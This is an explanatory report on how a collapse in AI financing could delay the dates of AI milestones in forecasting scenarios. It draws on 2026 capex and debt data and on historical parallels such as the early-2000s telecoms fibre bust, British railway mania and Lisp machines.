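# How a financing bust would shift the dates in AI scenarios

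## What a financing bust is and how it could change the date of an AI milestone

A financing bust in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry would be a sharp and lasting fall in the money that lenders and shareholders will supply to AI firms. A brief drop in share prices would not qualify, because companies can keep borrowing and building through it. A bust matters for AI forecasts because the most capable systems need very large amounts of computing power (compute), and the firms that provide it no longer pay for all of it out of their own earnings.

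A financing bust could either delay AI capabilities or just change who owns the hardware. With less money, firms would buy fewer chips and open fewer data centres, so capabilities that depend on those machines would arrive later, perhaps by years. But chips keep working after the company that bought them fails, so a new owner could take them over at a fraction of their cost and put them to the same use, much as happened to the fibre-optic networks of telecoms firms that went bankrupt in the early 2000s. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance, leaves room for both outcomes. He told Columbia Business School that large buildouts often end in too much debt and failed investments, but that the investments can still be important and productive.

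AI scenarios are written accounts of how AI may develop, with dates for the main events. These events, called milestones, are capabilities such as an AI that can do a skilled coder's whole job. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented AI company month by month, and the company has such a coder in 2027. Scenario writers often set dates by extending a trend. One common choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons have lengthened for years, but compute grew steeply over the same years, so anyone who extends the trend to 2030 also assumes that compute will keep growing at something like its past rate.

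### From money to milestone

A fall in funding has to pass through several steps before it moves the date of an AI milestone, and its size can change along the way. Firms raise money, for example by selling bonds, and use it for capital spending (capex) on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Capex adds to the compute stock, which is all the AI computing capacity in service at a given time. Developers use part of that stock for training and experiments (R&D compute) and the rest to serve customers. R&D compute and researchers' ideas together produce capability.

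Capex does not follow funding exactly, because shortages of power, chips and finished buildings also limit it. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft had lowered its expected spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. When a shortage like this limits how fast a firm can build, the firm could lose some of its funding without building more slowly.

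At first, the compute stock falls below plan by a smaller percentage than capex does, because it includes everything that firms bought in earlier years. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and plans to add another 100 over the next year. If it loses half its budget and adds only 50, it ends the year with 150 units instead of 200, which is only a quarter below plan. This example ignores the retirement of old chips and changes in chip prices, which might well fall in a bust and let each remaining dollar buy more. If the shortage of money lasts, the gap widens, because the company had planned to add more compute each year than the year before.

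A financing bust would reduce computing capacity after a delay, because a large data centre commonly takes more than a year to go from the decision to build to first use. That time can lengthen. For example, power transmission delays have pushed the opening of a Chicago facility owned by Edged Compute into 2028, according to a Reuters analysis in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. If investors withheld money in 2027, the resulting shortage of machines would therefore come mostly in 2028 and 2029.

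R&D compute could fall by more or by less than the total stock of compute. A developer that can no longer raise money from investors has a reason to move machines from experiments to paying customers. If customers leave too, idle machines become cheap to use for research, provided somebody still pays for the electricity and the researchers. Capability also improves when researchers find methods that need less compute. That progress would soften the effect of a bust but not remove it, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

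### Who pays for AI capacity

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capex of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). These four and Oracle are the main hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. They still get most of their money from their own businesses, but in the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations. This was the first time capex exceeded operating cash in data going back to 2011 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*).

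These totals give a rough idea of how much the hyperscalers depend on outside financing. If the five had raised no new debt or equity and still paid their $37 billion of dividends, together they would have been about $51 billion short, or 9% of their capex. They could have covered part of that from reserves. But the combined figure understates the exposure of individual firms, since Amazon can't spend Microsoft's surplus. In the third quarter, Amazon had $75.9 billion of capex and $42.4 billion of operating cash, so it would have had to cut capex by 44% to fund it from that cash alone.

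The gap is also growing. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the five spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow (operating cash minus capex) to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. On his numbers, they will need the most outside money in the next two years. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit for the asset manager Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, so he is not a disinterested forecaster.

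The simplest of the several ways the industry raises outside money is the corporate bond, which a hyperscaler repays from the earnings of its whole business. Hyperscalers had sold $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by the start of December, out of more than $500 billion of AI-related debt, according to the Reuters analysis in CNA.

Another route is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that borrows to build one project and often leases it to a hyperscaler. The largest example is Meta's campus in Louisiana. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint SPV issued $27.3 billion of debt, according to *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh. The debt is "bankruptcy remote" from Meta, which means the law keeps the SPV's affairs separate from Meta's if either fails.

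Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips and borrow heavily to buy them. CoreWeave, a prominent one, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies and have paid for much of it by selling shares to private investors. Some now sell shares to the public too, including Anthropic, which listed in November. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) estimate American stock market listings of all kinds will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Suppliers also provide funding. In circular financing, a chipmaker invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its chips.

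Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that equity will supply 60% of the money for the buildout and debt 40%. Computing equipment takes about half of the total investment, and hyperscalers buy it mostly with their own money. Most of the borrowing goes into data centres, where debt covers around 70% of the cost.

### Equity corrections and credit corrections

Shareholders and lenders can withdraw separately, and they do not hurt the same firms first.

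An equity correction is a large fall in share prices and private valuations. It makes selling new shares a more expensive way to raise money, though it doesn't reduce the cash a company already has. A developer that investors value at $1 trillion can raise $30 billion by selling a 3% stake. At a valuation of $250 billion, it would have to sell 12%, and its existing owners may refuse or new investors may not come forward. Developers whose costs exceed their revenue would be in trouble first, because they have few other ways to pay for compute.

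Until recently, a fall in share prices posed little threat to hyperscalers' funding because they were buying back shares, not selling them. But Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter, Murugaboopathy reports, and Meta has announced a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion in equity, according to *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026), an article in the Israeli business daily Globes. A profitable company can usually borrow when its shares are cheap, so an equity correction alone would inconvenience these firms rather than halt their investment.

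A credit correction is a fall in lending, or a rise in its price, that stops projects that depend on borrowing. Investors measure the price by the spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays above a safe benchmark, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). SPVs and neoclouds are the most exposed, because they borrow most of what they spend and have no profits from another business to draw on. The 2026 sell-off in AI debt fitted this pattern. Over the three months to early December, the median spread on data-centre project bonds rose by 118 basis points, according to the Reuters analysis, compared with 15 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Oracle's spread rose by 178 basis points even though it is also a hyperscaler; its debts are far larger than the cash it generates.

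Borrowed money pays mainly for data centres, while hyperscalers spend their own money mainly on chips. A credit correction could therefore leave a company that can afford chips unable to find a building with power to run them. Hyperscalers could respond by paying for more of the buildings themselves, as they used to, but they would then have less left for chips.

One kind of correction can cause the other. If a developer cannot sell shares, it may fail to pay for the compute it has promised to rent. The neocloud or SPV that counted on the rent then looks riskier to lenders, who charge it more or refuse to lend. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and thinks stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to another.

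### What bankruptcy does to a data centre

Bankruptcy settles who bears the losses on an asset. Whether the asset goes on working is a separate matter.

In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts can ask a court for protection under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code. While the case runs, lenders may not seize its property, and its managers keep the business open, often with a new loan that ranks ahead of the old ones. By law, secured lenders, who hold a claim on particular assets such as chips or a building, are paid first from the value of those assets. Unsecured lenders share what is left, and shareholders come last and usually lose everything. Creditors receive either cash from a sale of the assets or shares in the reorganised company, which make them its owners.

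This ranking affects interest rates long before any court is involved. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5% at the start of December, but the company expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which it was securing with chips. Lenders evidently think a claim on the chips is worth a good deal even if the company fails.

An invented example shows why a data centre may keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. A neocloud spends $10 billion on a data centre full of chips, $7 billion of it borrowed. It expects revenue of $4 billion a year, from which it must pay $1 billion in running costs (electricity, staff, repairs) and $2 billion to its lenders. Then rental prices halve, and revenue falls to $2 billion. That leaves $1 billion after running costs, half of what the lenders are due, and the company goes bankrupt. But running the chips still earns $1 billion a year more than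 switching them off, so a buyer who pays $3 billion gets the money back in three years. This is a distressed sale, in which an owner that cannot pay its debts sells for far less than cost. The shareholders lose their $3 billion and the lenders recover $3 billion of their $7 billion, but customers may notice little besides the change of supplier. An owner would do better to turn the machines off only if revenue fell below $1 billion.

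So the outcome depends on whether customers keep paying, and there is some evidence that they intend to. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their company's AI budget. However, they answered before the autumn sell-off, and companies can change their budget plans. According to Realtid, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* also notes that the debts run for longer than the useful life of much of what they pay for, especially advanced chips. A buyer of three-year-old chips will soon need new money to replace them.

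An unfinished data centre, by contrast, has no revenue to offset its running costs, and a new owner has to supply the rest of the construction money when such money is scarce. Brill writes that credit investors increasingly prefer completed projects to those still under construction. The two rival answers may therefore both be right, but about different data centres. Bankruptcy would tend to transfer open data centres to new owners and postpone or cancel unfinished ones.

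### What the size of the delay depends on

How much a bust would shift a milestone's date depends on how far spending falls, how long it stays down, and whether existing machines stay in use for AI research.

The hyperscalers' operating cash sets a floor on how far spending could fall, and at 2026 levels that floor is high. It is uncertain how firm the floor is, because part of that cash comes from developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money, and that part would shrink if the investors left. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

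The length of a bust matters because of the lead time between financing data centres and running them. If lending stopped for a few months, builders could draw on reserves to finish what they had begun, and the compute stock might be hardly any smaller as a result. If lending stayed scarce for several years, whole generations of data centres would not be built. The start date also matters, because a bust that began in 2027 would come too late to remove much of the compute behind a milestone dated 2027 but would affect one dated 2030 far more.

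The use of existing machines is the hardest of the three to judge, because a data centre can stay busy under a new owner but no longer be used for AI research. The new owner might rent it out to run customer-service software. A bust could also help research, because if rental prices halve, a developer with the same research budget can rent twice the compute. But a developer that has lost its investors may have no research budget left.

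## What happened to networks, prices and schedules after the telecoms bust

The fibre-optic networks of companies that went bankrupt in the early 2000s are the usual example of infrastructure that stayed in use after its investors lost their money. In the popular account, the networks' cheap capacity later made online video and the modern internet possible. That account is about who ended up with the cable, but for AI forecasts it matters just as much whether the bust changed when new services and equipment arrived.

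### What the builders expected

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and traces both to changes in technology and regulation. According to Noam's *Fundamental instability* (2006), capital spending on long-distance networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, reaching about three and a half times its initial level. The industry took on more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide.

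Only part of that money went into cable. Daniel Gross, writing for NYU Stern in 2002, estimated that builders spent about $30 billion laying 90 million miles of fibre. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts the figure at more than $100 billion for the United States. Neither source states what its figure covers, which matters because trenches and electronics cost far more than the glass. The mileage also counts each fibre separately, and one cable can hold hundreds of fibres, so a mile of cable may count as several hundred fibre miles.

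Builders and their investors justified the spending because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth a year. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that US fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

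Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed in *Internet growth* that this could not be true. Good measurements were last available for the end of 1994, when the internet's long-distance backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have multiplied that by almost 17 million in six years. Even spread over 500 million users, a generous count for 2000, the traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second per user, day and night. Most users had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

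Odlyzko estimated that traffic had doubled about once a year since 1997. He gave a range, growth of 70% to 150% a year, because most providers kept their figures secret. Other estimates were much closer to his than to the popular figure. RHK, a consulting firm, thought traffic was growing by about 200% a year. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, put the doubling time at 12 to 18 months, based partly on Odlyzko's work.

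The 100-day figure had some basis in fact, since traffic had doubled every three or four months for a while in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, traced the figure to a US Department of Commerce white paper of April 1998, which credited it to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), the white paper had taken it from a report by the software company Inktomi that used data only up to the end of 1996. Odlyzko (2010) added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity on their own network, not internet traffic.

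The internet was also still a small part of the telecoms business. At the end of 1997 it used only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a talk from December 2002. Voice calls used 45% and grew by 10% a year. Private data lines used the other 45% and grew by 40% a year. Over four years, voice grows about 1.5 times at those rates and private lines 3.8 times, while the internet, doubling yearly, grows 16 times. Total demand then grows about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate for the four years to the end of 2001.

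Potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years. Companies laid enough cable to increase fibre miles fivefold, and new equipment increased each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold by sending many signals at once on different wavelengths of light. Carriers could have used all of this capacity only by fitting every fibre with the latest electronics. Even so, the gap between 500-fold and fourfold growth was too large for any plausible growth in traffic to close quickly.

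### Bankruptcies and falling prices

By 2002 more than 60 telecoms companies had gone bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Noam reports that the industry's shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide and its capital investment fell by half. Equipment makers suffered the worst damage. Shares in Corning, the largest producer of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?*

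People who used the networks noticed much less. Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecoms services was still increasing and that the crash was on the supplier side. He estimates that traffic on American backbones grew from 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 to between 80,000 and 140,000 in December 2002. That is a fourfold increase over two of the worst years of the bust, equivalent to doubling every year.

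Circuit prices fell by 50% to 70% every year between 1998 and 2003, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by Noam. At those rates, a circuit that cost $1,000 a month in 1998 would have cost between $2 and $31 a month five years later.

The bankruptcies explain only part of the fall in prices. Prices were already dropping steeply in 1998 and 1999, when money was still plentiful. Better technology could account for much of the fall. TeleGeography also found that the cost of adding long-distance bandwidth fell by 54% a year, enough to cut the cost of the same $1,000 circuit to about $21 in five years. Overbuilding forced carriers to pass the savings on to customers, and bankruptcy let the new owners survive on the lower prices because they no longer had the old debts to service.

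By the end of 2002, long-distance capacity was a minor expense for internet companies. Odlyzko calculated that buying capacity for the entire American backbone at market prices, and using only 30% of it, would cost about $2 billion a year, while internet connections for businesses brought in about $15 billion a year.

### From builders to new owners

Global Crossing built a worldwide network of undersea and land cables. Its planners correctly assumed that traffic would double every year, Odlyzko writes in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion on a network engineers' mailing list. But they wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals who expected much faster growth built their own cables, and the extra supply ruined the company.

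In mid-2001 Global Crossing's chief executive, Tom Casey, said its business plan was fully funded and that sales contracts had already recouped more than half of its construction costs. The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. It listed debts of $12.4 billion and assets of $22.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*. The asset figure is an accounting value and a poor guide to what the cables cost. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* put the cost of building the network at nearly $4 billion, based on the company's regulatory filings.

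In May 2002 two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and ST Telemedia, were offering $750 million for 79% of the restructured Global Crossing, but they could not agree on a price with its lenders. In August they agreed to pay $250 million for a majority share, as the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price* reported. The price for that 61.5% share implied that the whole company was worth about $400 million, down from about $950 million under the May offer. The lenders lost more than half of the remaining value in under three months by holding out.

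The transfer took another 16 months. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2003), officials at the US Department of Defense and the FBI feared that Hutchison might have ties to the Chinese government that could compromise a 99,000-mile network carrying American communications. Hutchison dropped out, and ST Telemedia, which belongs to the Singapore government's investment arm, paid the whole $250 million. The sale closed on 9 December 2003 (Lightwave, *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11*, 2003).

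Creditors received the other 38.5% of the shares, according to ST Telemedia, and the network still had 75,000 customers. Converge Digest reported that bankruptcy had cut the company's long-term debt and preferred stock from roughly $11 billion to $200 million of debt. Adding that debt to the implied value of the shares gives about $600 million for the whole company, or 15% of what its network had cost to build.

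In 2011 Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3.0 billion, including $1.1 billion of net debt, as Lightwave's *Level 3 to acquire Global Crossing* (2011) reported. The price was five times the 2003 value, although part of the increase must reflect money the owners had put in since. It was still less than the original construction cost. Together the two companies had 165,000 route miles of fibre, according to ST Telemedia's *Level 3 Completes Acquisition of Global Crossing* (2011). Level 3 had been one of the biggest spenders of the boom, at about $110 million a week, and had survived a 95% fall in its share price.

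Iridium sold for an even smaller fraction of its cost. It had invested around $6 billion in a satellite phone network that opened in November 1998, and it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, before the wider bust. Private investors eventually bought the company for $25 million, according to Caslon Analytics, less than half a cent per dollar invested. They kept the satellites working, since revenue now only had to cover running costs.

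A low price did not guarantee that a failed network business would recover, though. McLeodUSA, a regional phone company once worth more than $5 billion, went through bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005. When an engineer on the mailing list asked what had happened to the network that the energy company Enron had built, others could recall only a few addresses and routes, and one thought Enron had mostly used other companies' fibre.

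### How much of the fibre came into use

A fibre is dark until somebody attaches the lasers and electronics that send signals through it. In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to the Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Fierce Network gives the widely repeated figure that in 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre from the preceding few years. Noam found that more than 90% of some carriers' fibre was dark. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, writes that 85% to 95% of the fibre from the 1990s was still unused four years after the bust. He gives no source, and his magazine, Fortune, used generative AI for the first draft.

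These percentages exaggerate the waste. Most of the cost of a cable is in acquiring the right of way and digging the trench, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* points out, so it makes sense to install far more fibre than anyone needs at first. A carrier that lights only 20 of a cable's 432 fibres leaves 95% of them dark, but it avoids paying to dig again when traffic grows. Carriers also installed spare ducts, the pipes through which crews pull cable, often burying four and filling only one.

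IEEE ComSoc partly supports the popular story that the dark fibre eventually carried the internet's growth. It says much of the fibre sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming helped to absorb it in the early 2010s. Odlyzko doubts that this is the whole explanation. His impression from talking to people in the industry is that much of the fibre from around 2000 was never used because better fibre came on the market, and that carriers sometimes ran the new fibre through ducts left empty during the boom. He asks the other engineers for hard data, "even if only for one large carrier".

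None of them supplied any, and their own experience was mixed. One knew of a large city-owned network whose operators were abandoning old fibre and installing new cable with more and better strands. Another replied that old fibre may not suit the fastest long-distance links but would work for ordinary service within a city. A third argued that the vast majority of long-distance fibre from the period was a standard type that should still be usable. Communications of the ACM reported around 2012 that much of the capacity remained unlit and that nobody had a clear idea how much.

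The mixed evidence makes the usual story too simple, though it does not show that the dark fibre was worthless. New owners inherited fibre, ducts and rights of way together, and the ducts and rights of way may have been the more valuable part, since better fibre does not make them obsolete. The telecoms case is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that the next owner will use the technical equipment itself, and better evidence that they will reuse whatever is slow and expensive to build and does not depend on one generation of technology.

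### Which dates moved

Most accounts of the bust cover the cheap networks but not the schedules. Measuring a delay requires a pre-bust forecast of when something would arrive and the date it actually arrived, and such pairs are hard to find for telecoms.

The most comparable forecast did not slip. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in 1998 that data should exceed voice on American long-distance networks if internet traffic kept doubling every year. It did, despite the financial collapse. Voice traffic was around 53,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, and internet traffic alone was well above that by December 2002.

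Traffic later fell behind that pace. *Internet Traffic To Double* (MarkJ, 2003) reported that in February 2003 the research firm IDC expected worldwide traffic to grow about 29-fold by the end of 2007, close to a doubling every year. Odlyzko's later estimates put US traffic at the end of 2007 at 750,000 to 1.25 million terabytes a month, about nine times the level of December 2002. If it had doubled every year, it would have reached that level early in 2006, so US traffic was almost two years behind. The bust may have contributed, for example by making it harder to finance connections to homes. But a shortage of long-distance capacity cannot have been the reason, because so much of it was idle.

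The slump in cable construction lasted much longer. Companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade after the crash, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles in the United States, the most since 2000. A forecast of fibre miles made in 2000 would have been wrong by about ten years, though internet users would hardly have noticed the delay.

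**Faster long-distance links.** In 2000 the best links in service carried 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each wavelength of light, and manufacturers were working on 40 Gb/s. Large carriers put 40 Gb/s links into their national networks around 2007 and 2008. It is hard to find a reliable forecast from around 2000 that predicted a year for this, so the length of any delay is uncertain.

Lack of money is one possible reason for the wait, since Noam writes that telecoms R&D "withered" after the crash. But carriers also had little need for the faster links. The busiest internet route in the country, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 Gb/s in mid-2002. A single fibre with 80 wavelengths of 10 Gb/s could carry 800 Gb/s, more than twice the traffic of all the American backbones combined. A carrier that ran short could light another fibre in the same cable. We cannot separate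 these two causes from the history of one industry alone, so statistical studies of R&D after 2000 are also useful.

**All-optical networks.** Long-distance networks convert light into electrical signals and back at switching points. During the boom, engineers hoped to remove this step with switches that redirect the light itself. IEEE ComSoc recalls the all-optical network as the "talk of the town" between 1998 and 2000 and says that nobody has built one anywhere in the 27 years since. That judgement applies only to the complete design, because carriers do use some of its parts, including devices that add or remove single wavelengths. A dated forecast is again hard to find, but a technology still missing after two decades of recovery probably had problems that more money in 2001 would not have solved.

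**Home broadband.** The Deseret News reported in 2001 that there was a glut of long-distance fibre but a shortage of fast connections to homes and offices. Cheap backbone capacity could do little to ease that shortage. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that a broadband customer with an average flow of 20,000 bits per second would need only about $3 worth of backbone capacity a month. If new owners had given their capacity away, the customer's internet provider would have saved only that $3 a month, and nearly all its other costs lay in the local network.

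There seems to be no well-known forecast from before 2001 against which to measure how late home broadband was. Noam describes healthy growth in subscriptions after 2001, and by 2007 about half of American adults had broadband at home. The phone and cable companies that sold it were mostly established businesses with steady revenue, which is probably one reason it kept spreading while the companies building long-distance networks were failing.

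**Online video.** Kevin O'Hara, a co-founder of Level 3, recalls that executives expected traffic from video streaming and games, but he doesn't say by what year. At the end of 2002, Odlyzko found that streaming was still a negligible share of traffic at the University of Wisconsin. YouTube opened in 2005, Netflix began streaming films in 2007, and video filled a good part of the spare fibre in the early 2010s.

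Video arrived too late to save a company that had borrowed in 1999 on the promise of it, but it was not clearly late by the ordinary standards of new technology. Odlyzko had argued before the worst of the crash that new internet products and services still took about a decade to spread widely, and video roughly kept to that timetable. However, in the same talk in which he reported the negligible share of streaming, he wrongly predicted that people would mostly download video files and watch them later.

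Cheap capacity might also have brought some services forward, and one of Odlyzko's examples offers a small test. In December 1998 SWITCH, the Swiss university network, tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States from 8 to 24 million bits per second. Traffic jumped briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew by 88% a year while capacity grew by 165%. One link serving academic institutions can't settle the question, but this example suggests that people's habits and software affected traffic growth more than the supply of bandwidth did.

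The telecoms bust delayed construction and possibly equipment, but had much less visible effect on services. One reason is that carriers already had far more capacity than they could use when the money ran out, so users could rely on the surplus for years. If a financing bust came while AI developers were still short of compute, they would have no surplus to use, and a pause in building would affect their work much sooner.

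### Railways and Lisp machines

The British railway mania of the 1840s left behind assets that people used almost at once. Investors put the equivalent of more than 7% of the country's GDP into railways, and the network nearly quintupled to 7,300 miles between 1840 and 1852. It earned only a quarter of the revenue its builders had expected, according to Odlyzko's figures in the IEEE ComSoc article, and shareholders lost heavily. But revenue covered running expenses, so hardly any of the finished lines fell out of use, he told Transformer for *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*

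His remark covers only the lines that companies completed. Parliament authorised many others that nobody built, and towns that had expected a station on one of them had to wait or go without. Finished lines could also be used sooner than dark fibre, because a railway company could run trains as soon as the track was ready, without waiting for customers to buy new equipment.

Some hardware loses its use altogether. In the 1980s, companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of American AI research. These computers sold well during a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by following many rules. But the makers of general-purpose workstations had much larger markets and improved their machines faster. By about 1987 a workstation could run Lisp well enough for most customers at a much lower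 price, and the market for the specialised computers collapsed.

Distressed sales could do little to keep Lisp machines in use, because anyone who wanted to run Lisp could buy a better computer from another company. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Programmers who still needed Lisp ran it on ordinary workstations. Railway lines, by contrast, had no close substitute, and using a buried duct was still cheaper than digging a new trench.

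## What studies of past credit and equity shocks found about innovation

Economists try to separate the effects of lost funding from those of weak demand, which cannot be told apart in the history of the telecoms bust. They compare firms, places or periods that were similar except in their access to outside money, and usually measure innovation by patents or by spending on research and development (R&D).

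### Share sales and R&D in the dot-com bust

American high-tech companies raised their R&D spending sharply in the 1990s. In *Financing innovation and growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) estimated how a firm's R&D responded to its cash flow and its sales of new shares. Both had significant effects at young firms but not at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the increase in R&D.

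Young firms spent an average of 19% of their assets on R&D each year, twice the share at mature firms, according to Martinsson's *Equity Financing and Innovation* (2009). The paper counted a firm as young for about its first 15 years on the stock market.

*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, studied what happened when funding ran out. It covered six American industries from 1970 to 2004, including computers, electronic components and drugs, and compared newer firms, which went public from 1970 onwards, with established firms, which were already public by then.

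A firm with a promising project is likely to sell shares and hire researchers at the same time, so a correlation between share sales and R&D would be weak evidence that the sales funded the R&D. To address this, Brown and Petersen predicted each firm's share sales from its figures three and four years earlier, and adjusted for changes that affected a whole industry in a particular year. With these adjustments, an extra dollar of share sales raised a newer firm's R&D by about 15 cents in the same year. They found no such effect at established firms.

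The collapse of the Nasdaq, the exchange where nearly all the newer firms listed their shares, provided a further test.

| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by newer firms ($ billion, 2000 prices) | 8.5 | 45.3 | 7.9 |
| Median R&D at newer firms (% of assets) | 15.4 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| Median R&D at established firms (% of assets) | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Newer firms sold 83% fewer new shares in 2002 than in 2000, and their median ratio of R&D to assets fell by 30%. The ratio was still well below its 1990s level in 2004. Established firms in the same industries hardly changed their R&D after 2000, so a general loss of technical opportunities probably doesn't explain the newer firms' cuts. That explanation remains possible, because customers may have abandoned the newer firms first. The ratios may also misstate the cuts in dollars, since a firm that sold many shares in 2000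 began the next year with more assets.

Total American R&D recovered much sooner. It fell in 2002 for the first time in almost 50 years but grew again in 2003 and 2004, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter in a US National Science Foundation report.

An AI developer whose costs exceed its revenue resembles the newer firms. If it failed to raise a planned $30 billion, the 15-cent estimate would imply a cut of $4.5 billion in that year's R&D. The real cut could be much larger. The estimate covers only the first year, and the firms in the sample presumably saved much of what they raised or spent it on other things. A developer that has to pay for rented compute every month can do less of either. Martinsson also notes that the 2009 study left out firms whose cash flow over the whole period was negative, and those firms may be most like a developer that loses money for years.

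Hyperscalers look more like the established firms. Hall and Lerner's survey of this research, *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, concludes that large companies prefer to pay for R&D from internal funds and manage their cash flow so they can. That has become harder for hyperscalers now that their capex exceeds their operating cash flow. They could protect their research staff by cutting other spending, but cutting data centres would reduce the compute those staff need.

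The American estimate may not apply everywhere. Martinsson used a similar method on about 700 high-tech firms in the United Kingdom and nine other European countries between 1995 and 2004. Share sales raised R&D at newer British firms much as they did in the United States. In the other nine countries, newer firms' share sales fell from a peak of 70% of assets to 9% in 2001, but he found no effect on their R&D. He attributes the difference to Britain relying more on stock markets and less on banks.

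### Which projects lose their funding first

A shortage of money can also change which ideas get tried. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that between 1985 and 2004 raised their first venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in young companies). Those funded in hot markets, when investors were backing many start-ups, were more likely to go bankrupt. But compared with successful start-ups from quieter periods, those that succeeded were worth more when they went public and produced more patents, which later patents cited more often.

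One possible reason is that exciting but risky technologies attract money, so the ideas cause the hot market rather than the reverse. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this using the amount raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Institutions that invest in private funds often set a combined budget for buyouts and VC, so a good period for buyout funds tends to bring more money to start-ups regardless of their ideas. The pattern remained, even when they compared investments that the same VC firm made at different times. The test assumes that buyout fund-raising does not predict investors' appetite for risk two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

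Their explanation is financing risk, the risk that a start-up cannot raise its next round even though its work is going well. An investor who backs a long experiment relies on other people to pay for the later stages. When money is scarce, a company that can soon support itself is a safer choice.

*Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared the patents of VC-backed companies with all American patents. VC-backed companies file better patents on average, but their innovation also rises and falls more with the economy. The paper traces the swings in the most innovative patenting to early-stage investments in start-up hubs. In a downturn, investors there tend to move early-stage money to less innovative companies closer to making a profit.

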